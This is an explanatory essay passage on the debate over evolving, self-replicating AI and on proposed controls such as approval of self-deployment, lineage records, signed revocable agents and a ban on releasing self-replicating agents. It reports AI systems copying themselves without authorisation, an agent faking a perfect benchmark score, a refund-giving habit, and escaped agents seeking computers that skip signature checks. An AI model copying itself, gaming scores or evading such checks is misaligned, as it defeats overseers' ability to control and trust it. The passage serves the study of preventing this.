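Müller and colleagues make the stronger case, but their argument applies to any complex, widely used AI system. Evolution makes the problem worse by producing new variants faster than developers can test them.

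### How close an ecosystem is, and how much precaution it justifies

Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, sometimes without authorisation. They present this as a way an ecosystem could start, not as evidence that evolution has begun. Besides copying, evolution would need inherited variation and selection. Boudry and Friederich treat most computer viruses as marginal cases of evolution because they spread without varying.

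The April paper asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage with a long history of natural selection in animals, while AI has always been under human control. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant that people knew before the pandemic how animal diseases reach humans, and that stricter rules could have blocked those routes.

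Boudry doubts that anyone had identified all the routes, and recalls that many experts thought influenza was the most likely source of the next pandemic. But regulators do not need such a precise forecast. Restricting markets in wild animals reduces the risk from viruses that nobody has identified, as Boudry partly concedes. Similarly, a rule about self-copying could reduce the risk of an agent escaping, even if nobody can predict which one would.

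The two sides also disagree about the burden of proof. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle and argue that, because some experts consider the collapse of society possible, policy should address the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion. Boudry points out that precaution can also do harm. For example, when several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots, they left people less protected against COVID-19, which caused far more clots.

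As Müller and colleagues state it, the precautionary principle is based on how bad an outcome would be, not on how likely it is or what prevention would cost, so the most pessimistic expert could determine the policy. But the version they quote, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, refers to "cost-effective measures". A narrow ban on releasing self-replicating agents, which Boudry supports, could meet that standard.

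Boudry thinks some AI will probably go feral eventually, through an accident or a malicious release, and that it would be hard to eradicate. The likely result would be an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with well-behaved AI systems helping the defenders. Boudry adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

That last comparison offers limited reassurance, because the hosts that biologists can study today are the ones that survived. Boudry also mentions that early humans wiped out many large animals, but sets this exception aside because feral AI would face other AI systems, not slow-witted prey. The forecast therefore depends on defenders having systems at least as capable as those that escape.

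### Central control of reproduction

*Evolvable AI* proposes controls on copying, inheritance and selection. The Brighter Side of News reports that people would have to approve any step an AI system takes to deploy or host itself, and would review adapters and merges before others could use them. The paper also recommends licences, staged releases, audits and routine tests for deception.

If central control worked, developers would know how many variants existed, where they were running and who had chosen them, but not what a new variant would do. Controlling reproduction therefore makes the direction of selection more predictable, though the results of selection can still be unwelcome, as the arithmetic market shows.

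The proposal depends on a barrier with almost no gaps. Even if the barrier stops 99.9 per cent of unauthorised attempts to copy, an agent that makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The proposal also depends on central control over copying, but once thousands of people have downloaded a model, each can copy and change it without asking the company that made it.

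Some laboratories already apply parts of this approach to their own experiments. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents, for example, ran in sandboxes, and The Brighter Side of News describes most current work on self-improving agents as similarly enclosed. These are individual teams' choices about their own systems and fall far short of central control over AI reproduction in general.

### Finding out whether a system can evolve

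Control of reproduction requires a way to recognise which systems need it. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking for five properties. The table applies them to four systems from earlier experiments:

| Property | Tierra | Darwin Gödel Machine | Arithmetic market | Service agent that gave refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes new agents | Yes | Yes, automatically | Yes, through the market's software | No |
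| Keeps or passes on changes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in its notes |
| Produces variation | Copying errors | Edits to its own code | Rewritten prompts | New notes |
| Faces selection | Competition for memory | Benchmark scores | Bankruptcy | Customer ratings |
| Can act on the outside world | No | Only in a sandbox | No | Simulated customers only |

The first three systems had everything they needed to evolve, but they could do little damage because they had no real access to the outside world. The number of properties a system has is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous it is. An agent with the first four would become far more worrying if someone connected it to cloud servers and a bank account.

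Such a check would help predict whether a system can evolve, but not what would evolve. It assumes that evaluators can see the whole system, including its memory and tools, and that they repeat the check when any of these change. Rana and Singh ask for measurable thresholds but mostly suggest simple bans, such as bans on unsupervised self-deployment and autonomous purchase of cloud computing. They do not specify how much variation or selection should trigger controls.

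They present the check as an addition to current rules. In their view, frameworks such as the European Union's AI Act and the risk-management framework of the US standards agency NIST do not by themselves identify when a system has become an evolving population. Those frameworks focus on matters such as intended use, capability and human oversight.

### Lineage records and revocable agents

Rana and Singh also want developers of powerful agents to keep lineage records covering prompts, memories, tools, adapters, merges and reward models. If one agent among 10,000 turns out to have a dangerous fault, the records could show that the fault arose in an ancestor with 300 active descendants. The developer could then examine those 300 first.

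This makes the spread of a known fault more predictable, though not the appearance of a new one. It works only if the records are complete, and code borrowed without a record would leave a gap. Merging also complicates the records, since an agent produced by ten generations of merging models in pairs can have 1,024 ancestors in the first generation alone.

The Darwin Gödel Machine team voluntarily kept such a record of the agents' code, and it helped them discover how one agent had obtained a false perfect score. Rana and Singh argue that developers should be required to keep records, but they cite no existing law that requires it.

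Their proposal for signed and revocable agents would let developers act on the records. A developer would digitally sign each approved version. Before running an agent, a computer would check that nobody had altered it and that the developer had not withdrawn approval. When a fault appeared, the developer could revoke the affected versions, and every computer that performed the check would refuse to run them.

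A developer could then predict which versions would run on cooperating computers. An escaped agent would look for computers that did not check signatures, so signatures are better suited to recalling faulty products than to stopping escaped agents. They also work poorly for agents that learn during use. A signature that covers an agent's memory becomes invalid with every new note, but if the signature leaves the memory out, the agent can develop a habit such as giving unjustified refunds while its signature remains valid. Rana and Singh do not name a laboratory that signs and revokes agents in this way.

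### A ban on releasing self-replicating agents

The two sides come closest to agreeing on a ban. It would not make the evolution of enclosed agents more predictable, but it would make an ecosystem that nobody controls less likely to start.

To enforce controls on AI reproduction, regulators would have to define self-replication. Many ordinary programs start extra copies of themselves when demand is high and stop them afterwards, so a workable rule would have to distinguish copying that a person has authorised and can reverse from copying that an agent can continue by itself. Developers would also need to detect the ability to self-replicate before release, which is difficult if it appears only in rare circumstances.

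Boudry endorses the proposed ban but cites no law that contains it. Boudry also does not expect perfect compliance, and predicts that some AI will eventually go feral. A ban could still reduce the number of escapes and delay the first one, which would give defenders more time to prepare. They would also need a way to detect agents whose makers had ignored the ban.
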